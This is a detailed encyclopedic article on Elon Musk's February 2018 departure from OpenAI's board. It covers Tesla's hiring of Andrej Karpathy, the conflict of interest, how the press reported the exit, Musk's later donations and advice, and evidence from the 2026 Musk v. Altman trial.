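# Elon Musk's departure from the OpenAI board in February 2018

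## Musk's two roles and Andrej Karpathy's move to Tesla in June 2017

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, helped to found the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI in December 2015 and left its board of directors in February 2018. OpenAI announced his departure on 20 February 2018 in a blog post about its donors, saying it would remove a potential future conflict as Tesla focused more on AI. Musk's reasons for leaving came into question again after he sued OpenAI and its leaders in federal court in August 2024. He added Microsoft as a defendant that November. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. It made public emails and private notes from 2017 and 2018, along with sworn testimony about those years. Some of that material concerns Tesla's hiring of an OpenAI researcher, Andrej Karpathy, in June 2017, when Musk was still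 on OpenAI's board.

### OpenAI's founding and its money

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Musk and Sam Altman of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, from Google, was research director, and Greg Brockman, from the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Karpathy was one of seven other founding members OpenAI listed, all engineers or scientists.

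The announcement also said that nine donors, among them Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud computing arm, had together "committed $1 billion". OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years, as Fortune (2015) also reported. Later accounts have sometimes been unclear about who made the commitment. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) described the sum as one that Musk alone had committed to give eventually, whereas OpenAI in 2015 attributed it to all nine donors and gave no breakdown.

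In a motion filed in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited its tax filings to put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, roughly 13 per cent of the pledge. According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026), which sent the case to trial, Musk gave about $38 million over the same period.

Musk's share of the funding was much larger at the start. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a blog post answering one of Musk's court filings, reproduces notes that Brockman took in November 2017. In them Musk complains that he had not expected to supply 70 per cent of the cash, and that "there are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed". The percentage is Musk's own, as Brockman wrote it down, and not an audited figure. If it is roughly right, OpenAI in 2017 depended for most of its money on its co-chair,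 who also headed a company that wanted its researchers.

### What a director owes a nonprofit

A director owes the organisation a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in its interest, which American lawyers usually divide in two. The duty of care requires a director to make decisions with reasonable attention and information. The duty of loyalty forbids a director to use the board seat, or what he learns from it, to benefit himself or another enterprise at the organisation's expense. In a business, that loyalty ultimately benefits the shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to the organisation and the purpose in its charter. OpenAI's stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and its founders had agreed not to organise it "for the private gain of any person".

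A person has a conflict of interest when they owe loyalty to two organisations whose interests may diverge. Having a conflict does not break any rule, though a director may break one by how they act while conflicted. Many people who run companies also sit on the boards of charities, which want them for their money and contacts. Directors in this position customarily disclose the other interest and let colleagues who do not share it make the decision.

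Recusal works less well for recruitment than for most other business. A researcher cannot work full time in two places, so when one employer hires him away, the other loses him. A laboratory's director also learns things that an outside recruiter would like to know, such as who does the best work, who is restless and which projects are going badly, and he still knows them after stepping out of a board vote. As Tesla's chief executive, Musk had a duty to do his best to find people for its self-driving project, which conflicted with his duty as an OpenAI director to help the laboratory keep its researchers.

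Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in September 2017 and later became its "chief futurist", testified in May 2026 about a staff meeting held when Musk stepped down. According to Local News Matters, Achiam said Musk told employees that Tesla planned to speed up its AI work and that he expected to recruit engineers who might otherwise work for OpenAI, which created a conflict. Tesla had already hired Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI in June 2017.

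### The hire as the press reported it

On 20 June 2017 Tesla confirmed that Karpathy was joining as Director of AI and Autopilot Vision, reporting directly to Musk. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the company was developing towards self-driving. In the same reshuffle, Chris Lattner, who had designed the Swift programming language at Apple, was leaving after about five months in charge of Autopilot's software. Tesla said in a statement that he "just wasn't the right fit for Tesla" (Engadget, *Tesla reshuffles its Autopilot self-driving team*, 2017), and Lattner tweeted that Tesla was not a good fit for him. Jim Keller, a chip architect who already ran Autopilot's hardware, took over the software as well.

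Tesla had also lost its head of computer vision, David Nistér, who left for the chipmaker Nvidia earlier in the year, as Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot* noted. Within a few months, Tesla lost the people who ran its vision work and its Autopilot software.

Computer vision mattered because a self-driving car must first work out what is around it. Many times a second, in rain and low sun, software has to turn a camera's grid of coloured dots into lane markings, parked cars, a cyclist or a red light. Nobody can write rules for every way a pedestrian might look, so researchers train neural networks to learn the patterns from very large collections of labelled pictures. Karpathy had worked on ImageNet, the best known of these collections, and his doctorate at Stanford was about getting a network to describe a whole picture. Tesla said in its statement that his system could identify an orange, spotted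 cat riding a skateboard with red wheels on a brown hardwood floor, where a simpler one would identify only a cat. Describing how objects in a scene relate to one another is close to what a car needs to do, since it must respond differently to a cyclist in its lane and one beside it.

MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's New AI Guru Could Help Its Cars Teach Themselves* (2017) suggested that Karpathy's second speciality, reinforcement learning, may have counted for even more. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and repeats whatever earns a reward. Google-owned DeepMind had used it to build AlphaGo, which played the board game Go with superhuman skill, and OpenAI was also working on it heavily. It appealed to carmakers because a program could practise a four-way stop in simulation, where crashes do no harm, instead of following rules that engineers had written by hand. Karpathy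 had written on his blog that the method generally scales badly where experiments are expensive, but that new approaches combined with plenty of real-world data might help. Tesla was collecting such data from its customers' cars. The magazine also took the appointment as a sign that self-driving was still some way from being solved.

MIT Technology Review wrote that Musk had "poached" Karpathy from a nonprofit "that Musk and others are funding". Engadget said Karpathy might know Musk well from the "Musk-backed OpenAI". Electrek called the laboratory "Elon Musk's OpenAI" and noted that Musk had often moved senior people between his companies, such as Robert Rose, a former SpaceX software director who briefly led the Autopilot team.

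None of the three reports mentioned that Musk was a director of OpenAI. The comparison with SpaceX shows why the omission matters. When Musk moves an engineer from one company he controls to another, the first company's other shareholders might have grounds to complain. Musk did not control OpenAI in that sense. It was a charity with other donors and a public purpose, and he was one of the people legally bound to look after it. "Poached" is more accurate, though the word usually describes hiring by a rival, and Musk was OpenAI's co-chair.

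### What the trial added

The public learned only in 2026 that Karpathy had worked on Autopilot before he joined Tesla. In its January post, OpenAI wrote that Musk had asked in early 2017 for a team to help fix the system, and that Scott Gray, Sutskever, Brockman and Karpathy "ended up devoting significant time" to it. OpenAI said this led Musk to recruit Karpathy.

OpenAI was a defendant making its case before trial, so its account deserves some skepticism. Brockman then repeated its substance under oath in May. He testified that he and three colleagues had worked on self-driving at Tesla over several months because Musk asked them to (The Verge, 2026). "It was pretty clear this was not something we could say no to," he said. A CNBC report on the same testimony, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*, adds that the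 work was free and consisted mainly of overhauling Tesla's approach to self-driving.

Two of the four were the men OpenAI had introduced in 2015 as its research director and chief technology officer. So for part of 2017, OpenAI, a charity, was using tax-deductible donations to pay its most senior technical staff while they worked on a product of Tesla, a listed company run by OpenAI's co-chair, Musk.

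The arrangement can be partly defended. OpenAI had announced at its founding that it would collaborate freely with other institutions and expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies". Self-driving is a serious test of machine perception, and researchers might well learn from a fleet of real cars. Charities are also allowed to help businesses in some circumstances. A lawyer would want to know who approved the arrangement, what OpenAI received in return, and whether Musk left the decision to others. Brockman's testimony on the last question is damaging to Musk, because if staff felt unable to refuse, nobody without an interest in Tesla was really deciding. However, Brockman was recalling events from nine years earlier, and he testified as a defendant whom Musk wanted the court to remove from OpenAI's leadership.

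The witnesses disagreed more directly about the hire. Brockman said that Musk came to him afterwards with "an apology and a confession". As The Verge reported it, Musk then told him, "I made an offer to Andrej to run autopilot and he accepted." Brockman also testified that neither Musk nor Karpathy had told him beforehand that Karpathy planned to leave.

Musk had given a different account the week before. When his own lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him, Musk said he had not asked Karpathy to leave OpenAI and had hired him only after Karpathy said he was leaving, according to The Verge's running log of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. When asked whether he had seriously recruited anyone else from OpenAI for Tesla, Musk answered, "I don't think so."

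In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, cited Karpathy's hiring to suggest that Musk had spent part of 2017 trying to draw OpenAI's top researchers to his other companies, despite his fiduciary duties as a director. Savitt also showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI to work at Neuralink". According to Bloomberg, Musk replied that "it's a free world" and that people should have the right to work where they want. He also testified that, as far as he knew, Neuralink had not poached anyone from OpenAI.

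The reply is right about Karpathy but does little to defend Musk. An employee may leave for a better job, and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is unusually protective of that freedom and voids most noncompete agreements. But Savitt's accusation concerned Musk's duty as a director. Karpathy's right to accept an offer does not settle whether Musk was free to make it, or to tell another of his companies that it could make its own offers.

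The two accounts of the hire given in court could both be true, because Karpathy may have told Musk that he was leaving without telling Brockman. A 2017 email from Musk to a Tesla vice-president, which Electrek quoted in its coverage of the trial, is consistent with either account. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," Musk wrote, adding that it had to be done. The remark most naturally suggests that Musk had lured away a researcher his colleagues wanted to keep, but he might have expected the same anger if Karpathy had already decided to leave. Neither account comes from Karpathy, who could say when he made that decision.

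Even on Musk's version of events, his loyalty to OpenAI is in question. A director who learns that one of the laboratory's founding researchers is thinking of leaving would ordinarily tell the people who run it, so that they could try to change his mind. If Brockman is right that he heard nothing until Karpathy had accepted the offer, Musk recruited Karpathy without telling him and apologised afterwards. The apology suggests that Musk saw the awkwardness, but it does not establish a breach of duty. The jury did not have to decide whether there was one, because it was considering Musk's claims against OpenAI and Microsoft.

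OpenAI's conduct in 2017 also weakens Savitt's charge somewhat. Its leaders knew about the Tesla work while it was going on and about the hire by June at the latest, yet Musk remained a director for another eight months. They may have thought the matter forgivable, or they may have needed his money too much to press it. Brockman's remark about not being able to refuse supports the second reading. By the time OpenAI wrote of a "potential future conflict" in February 2018, its researchers had already done months of work for Tesla, and Tesla had kept one of them, Karpathy, who emailed Musk early that year about joining OpenAI to Tesla.

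## The announcement of 20 February 2018 and how the press reported it

When Musk left the board, the public knew about Karpathy's move to Tesla but not about the unpaid work on Autopilot or the founders' emails. OpenAI (2018) announced the departure on Tuesday 20 February in a three-paragraph blog post, *OpenAI supporters*.

### The text of the post

OpenAI began by welcoming new donors: Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur; Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve; Michael Seibel of Y Combinator; Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype; and the Olympic athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. Reid Hoffman, one of the original nine donors, was "significantly increasing his contribution". OpenAI did not disclose any amounts. It also named as new advisors the writer Julia Galef, the entrepreneur Maran Nelson and the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel, who had just finished a sabbatical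 at the laboratory.

In the last two sentences of that paragraph, OpenAI wrote that Musk would leave the board but continue to give money and advice. Because Tesla was becoming "more focused on AI", OpenAI added, "this will eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon."

OpenAI's tax filing for 2018, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* summarises, confirms the departure. It lists Musk as "Resigned 22118", meaning 21 February, the day after the post, though OpenAI had already left him off the list of directors at the end of the post. The promise that he would keep donating and advising is much vaguer, with no sum, period or title.

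Musk's duties to OpenAI and Tesla had conflicted by June 2017 at the latest, when Tesla hired Karpathy away from OpenAI. But OpenAI called the conflict "potential" and "future", which implies that Musk did not yet have one.

OpenAI wrote that Musk's departure would eliminate a conflict of interest, but it did not say that this was why he was leaving. The statement could be true whatever his motive, since resigning after a quarrel would also have ended the conflict. Almost everyone took the conflict to be his motive, and OpenAI must have expected them to, since it offered no other explanation.

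The two sentences are also somewhat at odds. Resigning ended Musk's duty of loyalty as a director, so he could then recruit for Tesla without breaching it. That resolved the conflict if the concern was his legal position. But an advisor still learns much of what a director does, so if the concern was that Tesla might profit from what he learned at OpenAI, much of that risk remained.

According to the 2018 filing, as set out in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, OpenAI's chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the conflict-of-interest policy once a year and answered their questions. In the post, OpenAI did not mention the policy, quote or thank Musk, or write about self-driving, Autopilot, Karpathy or computer chips.

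In the second paragraph, OpenAI explained why it wanted more donors. It was preparing for a "next phase" that would require more spending on staff and computing power. It would continue its work on robotics and on a program that played the video game Dota 2, and in the coming months it would set out its principles and the policies it wanted governments to adopt.

OpenAI needed money when it announced Musk's departure. It had spent $28.7 million in 2017 and began 2018 with about $6.5 million in cash, less than three months' spending at that rate. It also owed about $3 million to its own officers, directors or key employees. During 2018 it received another $20 million that a donor had pledged in 2017, but its spending rose to $51.5 million that year. Musk, by his own account, had been supplying most of the cash. OpenAI therefore had good reason to announce his exit in the same paragraph as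 six new donors, and to add that he would keep giving.

### What Tesla had said about its AI work

The reference to Tesla was believable because Musk had recently been publicising the company's AI work. In December 2017 Tesla gave a party in Long Beach, California, during NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. "I wanted to make it clear that Tesla is serious about AI," Musk told the guests, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Is Building Dedicated Chips for Autopilot*. He said that Tesla was developing its own AI chips under Jim Keller, and that he thought they would be the best in the world. Keller and Karpathy then joined him on a panel chaired by Shivon Zilis, a technology investor who later became an OpenAI director.

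Huddleston (2017) reported the remarks for Fortune and found Musk more upbeat than in the summer, when he had called AI an "existential risk for human civilization".

Tesla's cars at the time used chips from Nvidia, whose main product was graphics processors. Running a neural network consists mostly of huge numbers of multiplications and additions, and a chip designed only for these can do more of them with less electricity, which matters in a battery-powered car. CNBC had reported in September 2017 that Tesla was already testing samples of such a chip, built on designs from the chipmaker AMD, according to Green Car Reports' *Tesla is designing its own computer chip for self-driving cars* (2017). CIO Dive, also drawing on CNBC, reported that more than 50 Tesla employees were working on the project and treated Karpathy's appointment as part of the same effort.

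Tesla was training its own neural networks and designing the processors to run them, rather than buying a driver-assistance system from a supplier, so it wanted to hire from the same small group of researchers as OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore right that Tesla was becoming "more focused on AI", but this explains less well why Musk left in February 2018 in particular. Tesla had released Autopilot two months before OpenAI's founding, and the public had known about its hiring of Karpathy for eight months and about its chip for more than two.

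### How reporters read the announcement

Most outlets accepted the explanation, and several stated it more firmly than OpenAI had. OpenAI had described an effect of the departure, but the BBC's *Elon Musk quits AI ethics research group* presented it as the motive, saying the decision "had been taken to avoid any conflict of interest", and omitted the words "potential" and "future". Tech Monitor wrote that Tesla's interest in AI "had created concerns over a conflict of interest", which placed the problem in the past, though it also observed that OpenAI had said little more about the decision. Business Standard's *Elon Musk leaves OpenAI Board to avoid conflict of interest with Tesla* (2018), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, quoted OpenAI's two sentences without comment.

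Reporters added the link to self-driving themselves. Business Insider's *Elon Musk is stepping down from the $1 billion AI organization* gave it as background, in a separate sentence after the quotation, but Fortune and the British trade magazine Computing attributed it to OpenAI. Fortune's *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) said OpenAI had stated that Musk was avoiding conflicts with Tesla's "AI-supported autonomous driving technology". Computing's *Elon Musk is leaving board of the non-profit AI safety group, OpenAI* also said OpenAI had announced a conflict with Tesla's research on autonomous driving. The reporters' guess was sensible, since Tesla used AI chiefly for self-driving, but readers had no way of knowing it was a guess.

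Many of these reports described OpenAI as a group that studied the safety or ethics of AI. A report on malicious uses of AI, which OpenAI and several research institutes had just published, encouraged this description. The nature of Musk's conflict of interest would depend on what kind of organization OpenAI was. Teslarati's *Elon Musk left OpenAI due to conflict of interest with Tesla* treated the resignation as logical and presented OpenAI as a would-be watchdog whose director was building the kind of system it watched. In its post, however, OpenAI described itself as a laboratory that wanted to make "consequential breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", and such a laboratory competes with Tesla for staff. Teslarati also wrote that the exit was "partly" due to Tesla's AI projects, but OpenAI had not used that word, and Teslarati suggested no other cause.

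Fred Lambert came closest to identifying the practical difficulty, in Electrek's *Elon Musk leaves Open AI’s board due to potential conflict*. He doubted that inside information was a big concern, because OpenAI's work was open-source. He thought hiring "might have been the bigger issue" and pointed to Karpathy, since someone who knew OpenAI's best people might be tempted to bring them to Tesla. Lambert was too quick to discount inside information, because directors can hear about plans and failures even when a laboratory publishes its finished work. His point about hiring holds up well and agrees with Joshua Achiam's testimony eight years later about what Musk told the staff.

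Two reports were sceptical. Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, noted that Tesla's cars relied heavily on AI and said it was "uncertain" why Musk foresaw a conflict now and not two years earlier. Nobody at OpenAI or Tesla had explained this publicly. Martin, in *Elon Musk steps down from OpenAI board to dodge “potential future conflict”*, published by ITPro, called the news a "small footnote" to an announcement about donors and thought it debatable how focused Tesla was on AI. Musk had described the company's use of AI as narrow and confined mainly to Autopilot. Martin's doubt is weaker than Motherboard's, because a narrow application can still need a large research team, and Tesla was by then paying for its own chip.

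Other writers took the announcement as news about Tesla's cars. Futurism's *Elon Musk’s Departure From OpenAI’s Board Might Mean Big Things for Tesla* suggested that people hoping for Level 5 autonomy "could take this new OpenAI development as a sign" that Tesla was getting closer to it. Level 5, the highest level on the industry's scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Futurism added that more than 35,000 customers had paid $3,000 each for a self-driving capability that did not yet exist.

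The idea spread quickly. A reader's summary in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Steps Down From AI Safety Group* said the exit "may mean that Tesla is closer" to Level 5. Live Science's *Why Elon Musk Is Stepping Down from AI Safety Group He Co-Founded* repeated the idea and credited it to a Futurism writer named "Elon Goodbye". No such person seems to exist. Futurism had put the subheading "Goodbye, Elon" above its first paragraph, and Live Science apparently took it for a byline.

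The evidence suggested otherwise. Tesla Motors Club's *Tesla Is Developing Custom Chip for A.I* (2017) reported that, in the same week as the December party, Musk had pushed back his forecast for full autonomy by another two years. A company also needs researchers most while a problem is unsolved, so a conflict over hiring does not indicate that the product is finished. MIT Technology Review had drawn the opposite conclusion from Karpathy's appointment.

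Some reports also contain factual errors. Business Insider and Futurism correctly dated the post to Tuesday, but Motherboard dated it to "late Monday evening", Computing to Wednesday and IANS to Thursday. Computing's date may only reflect the time difference between California and London. Motherboard also called Musk the chair of the board, though he had been co-chair with Altman.

A more serious mistake was to report a $1 billion pledge as money OpenAI had already received. Huddleston wrote that OpenAI had formed "with over $1 billion in donations", Motherboard that it "had raised over $1 billion", and Business Insider that it began with $1 billion in funding. OpenAI's filings show contributions of $13.8 million in 2016 and $33.2 million in 2017, or $47 million altogether. A reader who believed that OpenAI had a billion dollars would see little significance in a donor leaving the board,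 and might not think to ask how much Musk would go on giving or whether the new donors could make up for him.

None of these outlets reported a dispute inside OpenAI. Their only source on the departure was the post, and none quoted Musk or anyone at the laboratory beyond it. Musk gave the first public hint of a dispute a year later, when he tweeted about disagreements. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019) reported the tweet. OpenAI later published its own account of a struggle over control and a proposed merger with Tesla.

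### The board after Musk

OpenAI ended the post by naming the four remaining directors: Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky. It promised to "add another director soon" and to expand the board over time. Brockman and Sutskever were employees, and OpenAI's filing for the year lists Altman as president. Only Karnofsky came from outside the management. He had founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined the board in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, according to John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compiled from tax filings and archived web pages.

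Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had also left the board. OpenAI's filing for 2017 lists him as a director, but the post does not include him among the four directors or mention his departure.

It is less clear who joined next. Loeber dates Hoffman's arrival to March 2018, based on Hoffman's LinkedIn profile, and says Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, joined on 24 April. Sue Yoon followed in September, according to LinkedIn. Tasha McCauley also joined in 2018, but Loeber could not establish the date. OpenAI's filing for 2018 lists D'Angelo, Yoon and McCauley but not Hoffman, who first appears in the filing for 2019.

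The 2018 filing suggests that the list is incomplete. The tax form requires the number of voting directors at the end of the year, and OpenAI reported eight, but the filing lists only seven apart from Musk. Either OpenAI counted Musk ten months after he resigned, or it left out someone else, possibly Hoffman, whose larger gift it had announced in the same paragraph as Musk's exit. If Hoffman's LinkedIn date is right, he was the first person to join the board after Musk left. Otherwise it was probably D'Angelo, who joined two months after the post. In either case, OpenAI kept its promise to add a director soon.

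OpenAI's (2019) announcement of its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, now lists Zilis among the directors as of 11 March 2019. But McCambridge's *Human-Centered OpenAI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* gave the same list that year with Yoon in Zilis's place, and the 2019 tax filing also lists Yoon, not Zilis. OpenAI seems to have changed the name later without changing the date. Zilis, who later had children with Musk, first appears as a director in the tax filing for 2020.

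Conflicts of interest were also the stated reason for two later departures from the board. Karnofsky resigned in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Hoffman cited his investments when he stepped down in early 2023, although a note beneath Loeber's timeline, citing the news site Semafor, disputes that he left willingly. But D'Angelo remained a director while building Poe, a chat service that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with them, though Loeber thought he should have resigned. A director could evidently stay on with a conflict at least as direct as the one OpenAI described in February 2018.

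## What Musk gave, advised and said after leaving, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI said in February 2018 that Musk would continue to give it money and advice. He kept giving money, but much less than before and only for office rent.

### The money

In her January 2026 summary judgment order, reproduced by FindLaw, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treated the history of Musk's payments as undisputed. He gave OpenAI about $38 million, of which $12.7 million paid for its offices between September 2016 and September 2020. The other donations, which the judge described as $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, came to about $25.3 million, so he must have made only about five of these payments rather than eight. That would fit the Associated Press article *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, which dates his funding from December 2015 through May 2017. The article applies those dates to the whole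 $38 million, but Musk kept paying rent for another three years.

After he resigned, Musk paid just under $10 million, all of it for office space, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020. He had given about $28 million, nearly three quarters of his total, before he left the board. The payments after he left averaged less than $4 million a year, compared with $20 million a year during his quarterly donations. OpenAI spent $51.5 million in 2018, and Musk's rent payments covered roughly 7 per cent of that.

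OpenAI's post was literally correct that Musk would continue to donate. He had halted his quarterly donations in September 2017, so by February 2018 the rent seems to have been all he was still giving, and he kept paying it for two and a half years. But readers of the post could not have known that OpenAI's largest early donor had already stopped giving it cash for research. Musk's lawyers have also said that one of his companies leased the building. If so, he probably owed the landlord rent regardless of what he thought of OpenAI.

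### Why other totals circulate

Musk's own figure for how much he gave OpenAI has fallen over the years. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million, according to *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’* (Mollman, 2023). Two months later he told CNBC that the sum was "on the order of $50 million", the Indian newspaper The Tribune reported, adding that the news site TechCrunch could trace only $15 million. His federal complaint of August 2024 put it at $44.6 million, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk files lawsuit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman for tricking him*. Under cross-examination in April 2026 he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Bloomberg reported.

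TechCrunch's figure was probably so low because Musk gave through intermediaries, at first YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, and later donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund recommends where the money should go, but the fund owns the money and makes the grant. Anyone searching public tax filings for gifts from Musk to OpenAI would therefore miss much of what he gave.

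The difference between $44.6 million and $38 million is harder to explain. In an early breakdown, Musk's lawyers put his contributions at over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017 and about $3.5 million in each of the next two years. The last two figures agree well with the judge's account of the rent, so the extra $6.6 million or thereabouts must date from before he left and does not affect how much he gave afterwards.

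OpenAI (2024) wrote in a post replying to Musk's first lawsuit that it had raised "less than $45M from Elon" and more than $90 million from other donors. The $45 million is an upper limit, though people sometimes repeat it as a figure OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI later put the contributions it received from 2016 to 2020 at $133.2 million. If it was counting the same years both times, a Musk contribution of $38 million fits the post, since it leaves about $95 million from other donors, but $44.6 million does not, since it leaves less than $90 million.

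*Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) paraphrases Musk's lawyer as telling the court in February 2025 that Musk had put about $45 million into OpenAI "from its founding until 2018". That end date is more than two years too early, which makes Musk look less faithful to the promise than he was.

All these sums are far below the $1 billion that OpenAI's nine donors pledged in 2015. In its 2024 post, OpenAI quoted an email in which Musk proposed that figure and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The email may not have bound him legally, but it gives some support to reporters who have described the $1 billion as his promise. At trial, he argued that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

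### The advice

Musk's advice is harder to measure because he may have given some of it in person or by phone, and the only public emails are those that lawyers filed or OpenAI chose to publish. In those emails, Musk answered OpenAI's messages briefly or not at all, with one exception.

On 25 March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who relayed information between OpenAI and Musk, emailed him that he was "still technically on the board". She suggested a one-line resignation to send to Altman, effective 20 February. She also told him that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested, and that Altman wanted to discuss it with Musk. A month later she wrote that she had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Neuralink and Tesla, partly because Musk had left the board. She offered to move some back if he wished.

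OpenAI asked for Musk's opinion after he left the board. On 2 April 2018 Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI had said in February it would produce. Musk replied within the hour, "Sounds fine." On 31 August Altman sent him a term sheet, a summary of what investors would get, for the planned for-profit subsidiary OpenAI LP, but Musk did not answer.

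When Savitt asked him about that document at the trial, Musk said, "My testimony is I didn't read the fine print, just the headline" (Reuters, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit*, 2026). He added that Altman and others had reassured him OpenAI would continue as a nonprofit. Musk might have been expected to read the terms, since he was a founder who had agreed to advise OpenAI, and a subsidiary that would pay investors was the largest change it had yet considered. Reuters dated the term sheet to August 2017, but the judge dated it to 2018, which is more plausible because Altman was still working out the structure that spring.

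On 17 December Altman wrote to Musk about OpenAI's work on Dota, robot hands and language, and about a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. He offered to talk about fundraising in person. Musk replied "Sounds good" five minutes later and suggested meeting that Wednesday.

Nine days after that exchange, Musk sent the only substantial advice in the published emails, under the subject line "I feel I should reiterate". He wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and ended by saying he hoped he was wrong. OpenAI published the email in December 2024 as evidence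 that Musk had written it off.

Musk had a point when he said OpenAI needed a dramatic change in resources, and it later got one. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. But Musk did not suggest where a charity might find billions of dollars a year. Altman's answer was OpenAI LP. Musk had received the term sheet for it four months before giving this advice and had not replied.

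Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement of OpenAI LP on 6 March 2019 and asked if he had anything to add or edit. Musk again did not respond. On 11 March, he emailed Altman a Bloomberg story headlined "AI Research Group Co-Founded by Elon Musk Starts For-Profit Arm" and asked him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial stake in the new company. Altman answered, "on it."

OpenAI has described this request as Musk's "only feedback" on the advance copy, but the judge found that he had not replied to the draft and was responding to press coverage. He was reasonably protecting his own reputation, not advising OpenAI. His silence on the draft does not prove that he knew everything, since the judge saw no evidence that Altman told him OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit.

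### Musk's explanation in February 2019

By then Musk had publicly explained why he left. In mid-February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write plausible fake news, and held back the most capable version for fear of misuse. On 16 February Musk tweeted that he had not "been involved closely" with OpenAI for more than a year, as Bloomberg reported, and that he had no management or board oversight.

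By his own account, Musk had not been closely involved at any time since OpenAI promised that he would advise it. He had emailed OpenAI's leaders only seven weeks earlier, so he may have overstated his distance to separate himself from GPT-2. Futurism thought it unclear whether he still had any involvement, but he was paying for the office.

Musk attributed his departure partly to his workload, writing that he had to focus on "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI had not mentioned this reason in 2018, and it is unrelated to a conflict of interest. It is still plausible, since Tesla was struggling in early 2018 to build its Model 3 sedan fast enough. Futurism considered it the most likely explanation and guessed that the exit was more about time management than ideology.

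Musk also wrote that Tesla was competing for some of the same people as OpenAI. Of his explanations, this is the closest to the February 2018 post, and it is more exact because OpenAI had not specified what the two would compete for. He described the competition as already under way when he left, which Karpathy's move supports.

Musk's remaining reason was one OpenAI had not hinted at. "I didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do," he wrote, adding that "it was just better to part ways on good terms." He did not say what the team had wanted to do. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its decision to withhold it a year after he left, so he was probably not referring to either.

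In February 2020 MIT Technology Review published a profile of OpenAI that, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, accused it of swapping its ideals for cash. Musk responded on Twitter that OpenAI should be more open and that he had "only very limited insight" into it. Inverse covered his complaint alongside OpenAI's growing secrecy and recalled his 2019 tweet about disagreeing with the team. Presented together, the remarks suggest that he left because OpenAI was not open enough, but he had not said so.

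In September 2020, after news that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last rent payment eight days before OpenAI announced the licence, so he does not seem to have stopped paying in protest at it.

### Semafor's report of a failed takeover

On 24 March 2023, Semafor published the first detailed public account of a power struggle, *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*. Semafor reported that in early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and proposed to take control and run it himself. According to the article, Altman and the other founders refused, and Musk then left and "reneged on a massive planned donation".

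This would account for the unexplained disagreement of 2019. It also makes overwork a less convincing excuse for leaving, since running the laboratory would have taken more time than a board seat.

Semafor based its account on eight unnamed people "familiar with the inside story". OpenAI declined to comment and Musk did not respond. Semafor gave the official explanation some support, citing Karpathy's hiring as evidence of a real rivalry for talent. But it reported that few people at OpenAI believed this was why he was leaving, and that most employees reacted badly to his farewell speech, which focused on the conflict of interest. Achiam's testimony in 2026 confirmed that Musk gave staff that explanation, but not how many of them doubted it.

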